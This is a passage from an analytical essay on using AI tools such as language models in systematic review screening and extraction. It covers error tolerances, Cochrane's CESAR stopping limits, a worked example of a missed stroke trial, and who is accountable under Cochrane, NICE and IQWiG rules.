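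Among these studies, the Norwegian one is the most independent measurement of whole reviews, because the Norwegian Institute of Public Health uses the tools but does not sell them. The institute was still judging its own policy. Its paper *Implementing machine learning in an evidence synthesis group* had presented machine learning as a way to speed up reviews "without compromising quality". To guard against wishful thinking, Rose and colleagues published their plan beforehand and kept the statistician unaware of which reviews had used AI. They found no clear saving in hours or weeks, and did not measure quality.

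## How much error review users will accept

Saving time on a review is worthwhile only if the people who rely on the review accept the resulting errors. Flemyng, who heads editorial policy at Cochrane, writes in *Right tool, right job* that the field has not agreed on what counts as "good enough" for an AI tool. Cochrane has surveyed people about what they expect and has set numerical limits for its own study of AI tools.

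### What people say they would tolerate

Cochrane ran a survey for a month from June 2025, open to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI, and 92 people responded. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports that the expected recall for screening with AI was between 85% and 92.5% across questions that varied the type of review and the confidence in the result. The expected figure for data extraction was 95%.

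These figures are hard to interpret because, according to Flemyng, some respondents were confused about recall and precision, and about the difference between high and low confidence. Taken literally, an answer of 85% means that missing 15 in every 100 eligible studies is acceptable. Some respondents may have meant that, while others may have been guessing how well AI performs today. The respondents also chose to take part, and many may produce reviews rather than use them.

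Respondents supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions. We can't tell from a tool's recall whether it meets this condition, because recall doesn't measure how errors affect the review's findings.

*Trading certainty for speed* (Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2017) surveyed guideline developers and health policy decision-makers about rapid reviews, which skip or simplify some steps to finish sooner. Respondents imagined a systematic review that would take 18 months and certainly be right, and a rapid review that would take 3 months and might be wrong. They then marked the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept, on a scale from 0 to 50%.

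The median added risk of error that 325 people would accept was 10%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 5% and 15%. The median was 6.5% for a question about new drugs to prevent heart disease, where older drugs already existed. Across the scenarios, guideline developers accepted a median of 6% and decision-makers 10%. A few people would accept no added risk, and a few would accept 50%.

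The survey predates today's language models, and its respondents accepted risk in exchange for an answer 15 months sooner. Replacing one of two screeners with AI saves staff time but may hardly change when the review finishes. People who would accept a 10% risk for a faster answer might accept much less to save staff time. Wagner and colleagues also assumed a perfect systematic review for simplicity, so the 10% is on top of whatever errors a real one contains.

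A 10% risk of a wrong answer also does not correspond to a sensitivity of 90%, because a review can reach the right conclusion despite missing a tenth of its studies, and missing even one study can lead it to the wrong conclusion.

### CESAR's stopping limits

Flemyng gives two limits for CESAR, Cochrane's comparison of AI tools inside review updates. CESAR will drop a tool that crosses either limit at an interim analysis.

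| Measure | Stop if the observed value is | Stop if the upper 95% confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity (full texts only) | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Share of major errors in extraction | above 3% | above 2% |

The first limit is the minimum acceptable performance, and the second is the team's target. A tool may fall short of the target for now if the optimistic end of its confidence interval still reaches it.

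In his 2026 presentation, Gartlehner says that the sensitivity limits come from Cochrane's survey. The lower and upper limits are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers, so about a quarter of respondents expected a screening sensitivity of 80% or less. The survey's confusion over recall therefore affects these limits too. The limits for major errors come from the live comparison in which Claude drafted the extractions.

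His slides give somewhat different limits for extraction, with 90% and 98% for sensitivity and 3% and 2.5% for major errors. Neither he nor Flemyng explains the change. The abstract of Gartlehner's published protocol contains no figures, so anyone judging CESAR's decisions against its rules should take the limits from the full protocol.

The second limit on major errors is also ambiguous. The upper end of a confidence interval is the optimistic end for sensitivity but the pessimistic end for errors, and Flemyng's table refers to the upper limit throughout. If the team follows the table literally, it would stop a tool that made 12 major errors in 1,000 items, because the upper limit would be just above 2%. If the team uses the optimistic end instead, as her explanation implies, the tool could make 29 and continue.

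Even a 2% rate of major errors may be more than survey respondents had in mind, since these are errors that could change a conclusion. The comparison with Claude had about 148 items per study, so a 2% rate would mean about three major errors per study.

### How lenient the confidence rule is

The confidence rule for screening is easy to satisfy when there are few eligible studies. If a tool finds 18 of 20, its observed sensitivity is 90%, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is close to 99% by the exact method or 97% by another common method. Flemyng doesn't say which method CESAR uses, but the tool would continue under either.

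By the exact method, a tool can miss this many studies and stay in:

| Eligible studies | Fewest the tool can find | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 500 | 465 | 93% |

A tool with a true sensitivity of only 80% would have about a 41% chance of passing a test that requires it to find at least 17 of 20 studies. If the test used 50 studies, its chance of passing would fall to about 10%.

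This leniency makes sense for an interim analysis, where the team wants to remove hopeless tools without discarding a good one that performed badly by chance. But passing the interim analysis does not show that a tool is good enough. CESAR calls the second limit a "non-inferiority margin", a term that normally implies a much harder test, in which the lower end of the interval has to reach the margin. For the tool that found 18 of 20 studies, the lower end is 68%. A tool would have to find all of 72 eligible studies to raise it to 95%.

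### People would also fall short

In the live comparison with Claude, even the human-only method would fail both of CESAR's limits for sensitivity. Its extraction sensitivity was 86.5%, with an upper confidence limit of 87.3%. Its rate of major errors was 2.7%, which is under the 3% limit, but the whole confidence interval (2.4% to 3.1%) is above the 2% limit. The AI-assisted method did slightly better, with a sensitivity of 89.4% and a major error rate of 2.5%, but it would also fail.

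This holds only if the two studies define their measures the same way. Extraction sensitivity depends on how many details the reference standard contains. The same people will omit more from a form that asks for obscure details than from a short one.

A single human screener could also fail under CESAR's rules. In the crowd trial, one reviewer found 86.6% of eligible studies, with an upper confidence limit of 91.2%, so the rules would stop that reviewer but keep the pair.

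A tool should arguably meet a higher standard than a person, because it can repeat the same mistake in the reviews of thousands of teams, while a careless reviewer harms only one review. But a fixed error limit could lead a team to reject a tool for a worse alternative. If people scored 87% on the same items, dropping a tool that scored 91% would leave the review with more omissions. CESAR has a human control group, so its team will at least be able to see when this happens.

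### Averages and the worst review

A tool with high average recall can still fail badly in an individual review. *Beyond evaluation*, by the review-software company Covidence, describes a feature that would have excluded records automatically, using a classifier that predicts eligibility from the inclusion criteria. In Covidence's tests, recall averaged 98.6%, just above the 98% minimum that the company had set after surveying its users, but it ranged from 65.7% to 100% in individual reviews. Covidence decided not to release the feature.

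These figures come from the vendor, Covidence, which does not say how many reviews it tested. But it has little reason to exaggerate a failure that kept it from releasing the feature.

If the feature had found all the eligible studies in 24 reviews and 65.7% of those in a 25th, its average recall would have been 98.6%. At 65.7% recall, a review with 37 eligible trials, like the one on vitamins and Covid-19, would miss about 13 of them. The team could not know beforehand that its review would be the exception.

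Covidence sets the minimum performance for a feature by how serious an error would be and how much control the reviewer keeps. It required only 80 to 85% precision and recall for a feature that suggests who sponsored a study, because a wrong sponsor seldom changes a conclusion and the reviewer has to accept or reject each suggestion. Covidence released the feature after it reached 92.2% precision and 100% recall on 107 studies. Requiring less of a feature because a person makes the final decision assumes that the person will notice mistakes, and the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that.

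Covidence's users wanted 98% while Cochrane's respondents expected about 90%, but the figures may differ because they covered different uses of AI. Covidence's figure was for records that AI would exclude without a person deciding on each one. Cochrane's was for screening "with AI", which could mean using AI for triage, as a second reviewer or as a checker.

A standard can also count whole screenings instead of studies. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, researchers at IQWiG, the German health institute, and their colleagues planned to call a lone human screener sufficient only if they could be confident that at least 90% of screenings would succeed. A screening succeeded if the person found every relevant study or missed only studies that made no difference to the report's conclusion. With 33 screenings, a single failure would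 have lowered the lower confidence limit for the success rate to 87.5%. Covidence's feature might well have failed such a test despite its average.

### How often a missed study changes the answer

The same IQWiG project examined whether the studies its screeners missed would have changed the reports' conclusions. Three people separately screened each of 11 searches for the institute's reports on treatments and screening tests. Together, these single screenings missed 29 studies. The report teams would have found 24 of them anyway, in reference lists or study registers. The researchers recalculated the results without the other five, and no report's conclusion changed.

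The outcome was worse in the three agri-food reviews described earlier, where the studies that one less-experienced screener missed would have changed the findings of every review.

*Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2020) tested a setup closer to an AI second reviewer, although with an older machine-learning program called Abstrackr, by simulating screening for completed systematic reviews. The senior reviewer labelled 200 records to train the program, then screened only the records it predicted to be relevant. A second person read every record that the program or the senior reviewer had rejected. A relevant study was therefore missed only if it was wrongly excluded twice, at least once by a person.

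This arrangement missed zero to three of the studies in each final report (up to 14%) and saved a median of 26 hours. In the reviews with suitable meta-analyses, it missed one study, which had contributed to eight pooled results. Seven of these changed little without the study, but in the eighth the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter, from −1.53 to −1.17, and was no longer statistically significant. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that one missed study is too few to estimate how often a result would change this much.

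Gartlehner's claim that nobody has quantified this risk for AI seems too strong, given this experiment and a larger one from the year before. In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) recalculated 400 meta-analyses from 48 Cochrane reviews of medical tests. A program ranked the records, and simulated reviewers stopped reading once the pooled estimate of a test's accuracy seemed stable.

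The reviewers had found an average of only 70% of the eligible studies when they stopped, but the estimates differed from the final ones by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Some meta-analyses, however, were off by as much as 8 points, even with a cautious stopping rule and at least 20 studies to find.

A single study can change the estimate much more in a small meta-analysis than in a large one. Adding the last study moved the estimate by up to 16 points in meta-analyses with at least five studies, up to 4 points in those with at least ten, and no more than 1 point in those with at least 50. Norman and colleagues had to leave out most of the meta-analyses in the original reviews because they had only one or two studies, but a missed study could matter most in meta-analyses that small.

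Research on shorter searches gives a rough idea of what happens when a review loses about as many studies as a single screener misses. PubMed, a large database of medical papers, contains an estimated 84 to 90% of the studies that systematic reviews include. Norman and colleagues cite work by Nussbaumer-Streit and others in which searching only PubMed changed the conclusions of 36% of randomly chosen reviews, but only 11% of those with at least ten studies. The most common change was lower confidence in the answer rather than a different answer.

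Marshall, Marshall and colleagues simulated the same shortcut and others in 2,512 Cochrane reviews (*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, 2019). According to Norman and colleagues, searching only PubMed changed the pooled result by 5% or more in 19% of the meta-analyses, as often in favour of the treatment as against it.

The comparison with screening is only approximate, because studies missing from PubMed may differ from those a screener misses due to a vague abstract. Still, these results suggest that 36% of reviews could change in some way at a sensitivity of around 87%, well above the 10% that Wagner's respondents would accept. The two figures would be closer if only outright wrong answers counted.

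### Perfection, a pair or one person

People also disagree about what standard AI should have to meet. Wang and colleagues settle for human error rates, although they call it intuitive to demand zero errors from a tool whose output informs medical decisions.

Norman and colleagues argue that the usual research target of 95% recall is too low to guarantee an unchanged review, because missing even one study can change a conclusion. Only 100% recall would guarantee that. They also argue that 95% may be higher than necessary for a reviewer who wants an accurate estimate, provided that the missing studies are essentially a random sample.

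But a program's misses may not be random. Gates and colleagues found that Abstrackr correctly predicted the relevance of 88% of included studies with a high or unclear risk of bias, but only 80% of those with a low risk, so it was more likely to reject the more trustworthy studies. If a language model did the same, a review's result could be distorted even if few studies were lost.

According to the IQWiG project, missing studies can also damage a report's credibility, even when they don't affect its conclusion. A critic who finds one overlooked trial may reasonably wonder how many others the team missed.

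For users who accept some error, their judgement of an automated workflow can depend on whether they compare it with one human reviewer or two. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* compares one partly automated workflow with both. The workflow's sensitivity of 88 to 89% was near the top of the range for single reviewers. It looked slightly worse than a pair, missing up to 1.5% of the studies that were eligible after full-text screening, compared with an estimated 0 to 1% for pairs.

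People who use a review see only the final set of studies, so their tolerance for error should apply to the human and AI together. As the probability model showed, an AI with 80% sensitivity can be a useful second reviewer but a poor sole reviewer. CESAR's published limits don't distinguish between these roles, and they seem too strict for a second reviewer and too lenient for a sole reviewer.

### Where one person would otherwise work alone

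Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group makes a case for AI that avoids much of this dispute. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) point out that many rapid reviews already rely on one person to select studies or extract data. Cochrane's guidance lets a rapid review team switch from two abstract screeners to one if the two have agreed closely so far. The group suggests that AI could then recheck the abstracts that the remaining screener excluded, or act as a second reviewer for data extraction.

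Here the alternative is one person working unchecked, so the AI can meet a lower standard. If it can only flag exclusions for another look, it can't remove any study that the person kept. In the earlier example of 5,000 records, adding an AI checker reduced the number of eligible studies one person missed from 13 to 6.

The group expects this check to take "minimal extra effort", which may be optimistic. Rereading the 745 records the AI flagged in the example would take about 12 hours at a minute each, though a second person would need 83 hours to read everything.

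*Fit for purpose* reports interviews with eight people from organisations that use reviews, including guideline developers and a health insurer. The interviewees named single screening, in which only one reviewer screens each record, and a narrower search as the most acceptable ways to save time.

The group does not want AI to complete any step on its own and expects a person to verify all AI output and make the final decisions. It cites a review in which generative AI made wrong inclusion decisions in up to 29% of cases and wrong extractions in 4 to 31%.

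Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026) argue in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* that people who commission rapid reviews already accept more uncertainty, so they may more easily tolerate the uncertainty that AI adds. But the 10% that Wagner's respondents accepted was for the whole rapid review, including its narrower search and single reviewers, so any errors that AI adds have to fit within the same 10%. Using AI to check a lone reviewer's exclusions leaves more of that allowance for other shortcuts, while replacing the lone reviewer with AI may use it up.

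The case also depends on no second person being available. If a team could have used two screeners but chose one person with AI, the fair comparison would again be with two screeners.

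## Responsibility when an AI error reaches a clinical guideline

If a review wrongly leaves out a trial, a guideline panel may recommend a treatment it would otherwise have rejected, and doctors will follow the recommendation in good faith. The main evidence organisations hold the review's authors responsible for such an error, even if an AI made it. They are less clear about how much of the AI's work the authors must see. Someone also has to discover the error, and that depends on the records the team kept.

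### One missing trial, from abstract to patient

Suppose researchers are reviewing whether a drug prevents strokes, and their search finds five eligible trials. The abstract of the largest doesn't mention that patients were assigned at random, so the AI second reviewer rejects the trial. The human reviewer does too. Because they agree, no adjudicator looks at the record.

In the other four trials together, 80 of 2,000 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 110 of 2,000 on placebo. In the missing trial, 82 of 1,500 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 80 of 1,500 on placebo. The table treats the other four trials as one and weights the results by their precision. It assumes that 55 in every 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke.

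| | Without the missing trial | With the missing trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke on the drug, relative to placebo | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.55 to 0.96 | 0.70 to 1.05 |
| Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients | 15 | 8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2 to 25 prevented | 17 prevented to 3 extra |

An author who knows the field, a peer reviewer or one of a trial's investigators might notice that the trial is missing from a review's included studies. But they could not tell from the published review whether the search had missed it or the reviewers had rejected it, because reviews usually give only the number of records excluded on title and abstract. They would need the team's file of decisions, with both votes on each record.

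A rejection after full-text reading is easier to trace. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, asks for reasons for exclusion that are detailed enough to understand without reading the original paper. A reader who knew that a trial was randomised would spot the mistake if it was listed as "not randomised".

Next, the reviewers rate how certain the evidence is. Many use GRADE, which has four levels, from high to very low. Without the missing trial, the whole confidence interval is on the side of benefit, so they might leave the rating high. If the trial were included, the interval would include no effect, and they would probably lower the rating for imprecision. A methodologist checking the rating would find it consistent with the numbers in the review. GRADE raters are supposed to consider missing evidence, but the usual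 statistical checks can't detect one absent trial when only four are present. To find it, the methodologist would have to search for trials again or reread a sample of the excluded records.

The panel then weighs benefit against harm. If the drug causes 10 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, preventing 15 strokes may seem worth it, while preventing 8 may not. A panel member who remembers the trial or someone commenting on the draft guideline could object. Either would need the guideline to name the review behind the recommendation, and the review to list its trials and disclose where it used AI.

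Once doctors prescribe the drug, no patient's medical record would reveal the error. Bleeding is a known side effect, so it wouldn't alert a doctor to the mistake, and nobody can identify the strokes that the drug was wrongly expected to prevent. Finding the error would probably take a new review, or an update with a fresh search.

### What the authors answer for

Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued common rules in November 2025. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds authors accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the result. The stroke review's authors therefore can't pass responsibility for the missing trial to the model or its maker.

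Being accountable in this sense means having to explain and correct the error. The statement is a set of publishing rules, not a law, so it doesn't settle who deserves blame or whether an injured patient could sue. It also doesn't cover guideline panels. A panel decides for itself to rely on a review, so it surely shares some responsibility for the recommendation, but it can judge only what the authors disclose.

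The statement also requires human oversight, but people within Cochrane disagree about what that means. Flemyng writes that review authors meet the requirement if they take responsibility, show that the tool won't compromise the review, and fully report its use. For her, oversight is about "intentionality and accountability". Gartlehner and colleagues, whose rapid reviews group wants a person to verify every AI output, consider fully automating any step a breach of Cochrane's standards.

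Gartlehner co-wrote both statements, and the second is meant to complement the first, but they set different requirements for triage. If an AI working alone had excluded the stroke trial, a team could have satisfied Flemyng's account by testing the AI beforehand. Under the rapid reviews group's rule, someone should have looked at the excluded record.

### Whether an AI counts as one of the two people

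Cochrane advises its authors to follow the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Flemyng explains that RAISE currently requires authors who use any tool based on a language model to either verify the output themselves or validate the tool within their own review.

Verification and validation are very different conditions. In the definitions Cochrane reproduces, verification typically means that a person reads the whole output and corrects it where necessary. Validation means that the team measures the tool's performance in the review and finds it adequate, for example comparable to that of people. The team can then use the output without checking every item. The rule has at least one exception, since RAISE rates AI search agents as acceptable for getting an early sense of the literature, but not for the formal search.

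In their 2026 presentation *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe AI as "a companion, not a replacement" and list screening and data extraction among the tasks that need validation. Their example is a living review that will inform national policy. They suggest that the AI could make the decisions on titles and abstracts if it performs acceptably, the team can audit every decision, and the software flags disagreements.

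None of this guidance settles whether an AI may count as one of the two people Cochrane requires, and the answer seems to depend on the task. For screening titles and abstracts, a second person is desirable but not mandatory, so a team that validates an AI and uses it instead breaks no mandatory rule. For final eligibility decisions and outcome data, Cochrane requires at least two people working independently, and neither Flemyng nor the joint statement makes an exception that lets an AI count as one of them.

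The joint statement proposes AI as a second "reviewer", in quotation marks, but only for rapid reviews in which one person would otherwise screen alone. So on the most natural reading, AI cannot be the second reviewer where the two-reviewer rule is mandatory. A team could argue that validating the AI against human performance preserves the rigour the rule is meant to protect. The team would be wise to get Cochrane's agreement to that argument in the protocol, before anyone has seen which studies the AI excludes.

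### NICE and IQWiG

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* covers evidence submitted by others, including drug manufacturers and the groups that assess manufacturers' claims. The submitting organisation remains accountable for all of its evidence and must declare and justify any use of AI. It should discuss its plans with NICE and use AI to augment human involvement, not replace it.

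That principle could be read as either allowing or ruling out AI as a replacement for the second reviewer, since one fewer person would read each abstract but a person would still read every one. NICE does not rule on this arrangement, and *How this position statement was developed* states that NICE's list of possible AI uses, which includes systematic reviews, is not an endorsement. NICE last reviewed the position in August 2024, before many of today's models existed.

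Holding an organisation accountable after an error is a weak safeguard if the organisation gains from that error. A manufacturer whose AI missed an unfavourable trial of its own drug would have little reason to look for the mistake. An outside group could check, but only if the manufacturer shared its screening decisions as well as its results.

NICE's own practice is less demanding than double review. *Cochrane Randomised Controlled Trials (RCT) Classifier*, NICE's public record for the tool that identifies randomised trials, describes a quality check used with all its approaches to screening. Another reviewer screens 10% of the studies without seeing the earlier decisions, and a third settles any disagreement that discussion doesn't resolve. If the sample is random and includes excluded records, the stroke trial would have a one in ten chance of a second look. A check of this size can expose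 a careless screener or a badly configured tool, but it will usually miss a single wrongly excluded trial.

In the same record, NICE notes that the tool's decision "does not directly affect the public". This is true of each exclusion, but the stroke example shows that an exclusion can still affect the public indirectly.

IQWiG, the German institute, is stricter, because it still requires two people for every selection decision. Lenkewitz, who contributed to the presentation in which AI might make the decisions, works there, but the presentation isn't IQWiG policy. NICE protects itself by giving submitters some freedom over method and holding them responsible for the result, while IQWiG protects itself by fixing the method in advance. Neither approach guarantees that someone will find the stroke trial, because two people can also miss it.

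### Can authors answer for decisions they never saw?

One objection to these rules is that they make authors responsible in name only. If an AI discarded 4,000 records, the authors don't know why it rejected any particular one, so they can't explain or defend its decision on a trial it wrongly excluded.

Authors can, however, answer for how they chose and tested the tool. If they tested it on a fair sample, set an acceptable error rate beforehand and kept the results, they have a real defence even though their review missed one trial. The defence is much weaker if the sample was too small to measure the risk. As calculated earlier, a model that finds all ten eligible studies in a sample could still be missing three in ten overall.

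Defenders of the rules can also point out that lead authors are already responsible for work they haven't seen, such as abstracts that assistants screened and records that a database's search filter never returned. On this view, an AI is another assistant or piece of software.

A language model differs from both a human assistant and software such as a search filter in ways that matter after an error. The lead author can ask an assistant why she rejected the stroke trial, and the assistant may remember that she took "open-label" to mean that the trial was not randomised. A model asked the same question will give a plausible reason, but that may not be what caused the decision. Anyone can read a search filter's terms and run it again with the same result, whereas a language model may give a different answer the next day. Comparing the model to assistants and software is fair only if the team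 keeps enough information to replace what an assistant could explain or a filter's terms would show.

A second human reviewer also shares responsibility and can refuse to accept a decision. Suppose the lead author has advised the drug's manufacturer and proposes a late change to the criteria that would exclude a trial unfavourable to the drug. A colleague whose name will be on the paper can object or withdraw, whereas an AI applies whatever criteria the lead author puts in the prompt. The lead author could also reword the prompt until the model rejected the trial, then report only the final version.

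This argument deserves more weight than other objections, because guarding against bias is one of the purposes of double review. But a junior research assistant may not dare to contradict the person who pays her either, and a colleague can object without reading 5,000 abstracts. The team can have the AI do the second reading and keep most of this protection if a second person approves the criteria and the prompt, settles disagreements and can see every run of the model.

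The last argument concerns patients waiting for an answer. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared. Flemyng told the magazine that the current way of doing reviews is "not sustainable", but that there isn't enough evidence to roll out any of these tools everywhere.

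Delaying a review can harm patients, but perhaps fewer than a wrong recommendation would. Suppose 10,000 people a year become eligible for a treatment that prevents a net 8 serious events per 1,000 patients. Finishing its review two weeks sooner would spare about 3 people such an event. In the stroke example, the drug prevents 8 strokes and causes 10 bleeds per 1,000 patients. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, giving the drug to 10,000 people a year would cause a net 20 serious events a year, or 60 if the wrong recommendation stood for three years. On these figures, using AI to save two weeks would be justified only if it raised the chance of such a three-year error by less than about 5 percentage points.

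If an AI and a person together miss no more trials than two people do, there is no trade-off between speed and missed trials. But replacing one of two screeners may not make the review finish much sooner, so the case for using AI to reduce delay is stronger for triage, and strongest where the alternative is no review at all.

### Invented references and lost trials

The best-known error of language models is citing a paper that doesn't exist. It is also one of the easiest to expose, because anyone can look up the title, and a failed search is good evidence of a mistake. The authors can then delete the reference, but they also have to check whether any claim depended on it.

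An extraction error takes more work to find because the paper exists, and someone has to open it to see, for example, that the review reports 41 deaths instead of 14. A wrongly excluded trial is even harder to find because it leaves no false statement in the review to check.

Public criticism of AI errors will tend to focus on invented references, whether or not they do the most damage. A report with a fake citation may still reach the right conclusion. Checking the references of an AI-assisted review reveals almost nothing about how well the AI screened, because the references can all be correct even if the AI missed a trial that would have changed the result.

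Even when someone finds a lost trial, it may not be obvious that AI was at fault. Faulty PDF conversion may have given the model an incomplete paper, as may have happened in the orthopaedic test of GPT-5. An investigator needs to see the text the model received as well as its answer.

### Records for an audit

Under the joint statement, authors should report the tool's name and version, the dates of use, the purpose, the evidence that justified using it, and any interests they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts, outputs, data and code, and describe how they verified the output. Gartlehner and colleagues require Cochrane rapid reviews that use a generative model to report the model version and prompts.

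This is enough to tell readers where AI took part. Explaining the loss of one particular trial takes more detail:

| Question after the error | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the search find the trial? | The full list of records retrieved |
| Who excluded it? | Each vote, saved before the reviewers saw each other's |
| What did the AI read? | The exact text and prompt it received |
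| Did the team try other prompts? | A log of every run, including discarded ones |
| Did anyone overrule a vote to include it? | The adjudicator's decision and reason |

Review software could save all of this automatically, and the list of votes for 5,000 records would fit in a small file. Copyright may prevent a team from publishing abstracts or full papers, but the team can still publish each record's identifier and the decisions on it. Flemyng considers it a reason to reject a tool if nobody can monitor or audit its output.

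Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the joint guidance tells people what to do but not how. His complaint has some merit when it comes to audits. One team could publish its "outputs" as a list of 5,000 decisions and another as a single count of exclusions, but only the list would let anyone find the stroke trial.

### When the model changes

When a team investigates an error, the evidence is the model's saved output. Running the model again can only help to explain that output, because the developer may have withdrawn the original version, and even the same version can answer differently on another day. If the model now includes the stroke trial, that doesn't prove that it did so originally.

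Living reviews face the problem even without an error, because successive updates may use different versions of the AI. Before switching, a team can test the new version on studies already known to be eligible. This check is useful but limited. If the new version finds 37 out of 37 trials, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%. The result could also be inflated if the developer trained the new version on the published review.

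A fault in one version of a model can affect many reviews. If the model tends to reject trials whose abstracts don't mention random assignment, every team that used it with a similar prompt may have missed some eligible trials. The joint statement could spread such a fault further, because it lets authors justify using a tool by citing its properly justified use in a similar review. A team that does this also relies on the earlier team's test, including any weaknesses in it.

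In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a 2026 presentation to a US committee updating standards for systematic reviews, Thomas and Hair include monitoring AI use among the duties of organisations that produce reviews. An organisation that kept a register of the tools and versions used in each review could warn teams that had used a faulty version. Individual authors can't do this, because they don't know who else used the same version.

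### Correcting the review and the guideline

To correct the stroke review, the authors would first add the trial, recalculate the estimate and rate the certainty again. They should also recheck similar exclusions, since a model that rejected one trial for a vague abstract has probably rejected more. If they restore only the trial that a critic happened to find, the corrected review may still be wrong.

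When a review is corrected, someone has to tell the guideline panel that the drug prevents about 8 strokes per 1,000 patients instead of 15, and the panel has to decide whether its recommendation still holds. The review team is best placed to send that warning, but it may not know which guidelines have used its estimate. The guideline's publisher knows which reviews it used, but may not notice a correction. Unless one of them has the job of checking, the recommendation can stay wrong for years after the review is corrected.

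The notice of correction should also explain how the error happened, because "We have added one study" would be accurate but wouldn't warn other teams about the tool. A more useful notice would name the tool's version, describe the kind of abstract it rejected, and state whether the human reviewer had also rejected the trial.

### What vendors leave to users

Vendors have little reason to take on responsibility that the rules assign to authors. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide to using the company's software in line with RAISE, holds a review's authors fully responsible for its integrity, accuracy and completeness. The company describes its screening tool as validated, but still tells users to verify all of the tool's output or validate the tool in their own review. It also warns that the guide gives only the company's interpretation of RAISE, so users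 must read the original to make sure they comply.

The same guide cites an outside evaluation that found recall above 90% and time savings of about 85%. A customer who relied on that recall figure might miss up to one in ten eligible studies, and would be responsible for each omission.

Terms of use can also restrict what a team may do with its own material. Flemyng and Lenkewitz present three examples. One gives the company a licence to reproduce and exploit whatever users submit, another lets the developer train its models on content from individual accounts, and the third rules out such training. A team could break its own agreements by uploading copyrighted papers or unpublished trial data under the wrong terms. NICE leaves the submitting organisation to check copyright, business licences and who owns the tool's output.

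Some of the people who write the rules also build the tools. James Thomas co-wrote both RAISE and the joint statement, and he designed the review software EPPI-Reviewer. He declares this design role in a document for the National Academies, which convened the US committee. The joint statement's conflict-of-interest section mentions his role in RAISE but not the software. Rules that make authors ultimately responsible are convenient for toolmakers, although under the same rules developers should publish their tests, limitations and terms. The organisations behind the joint statement can only urge developers to do this, but they can refuse to publish authors who don't comply.
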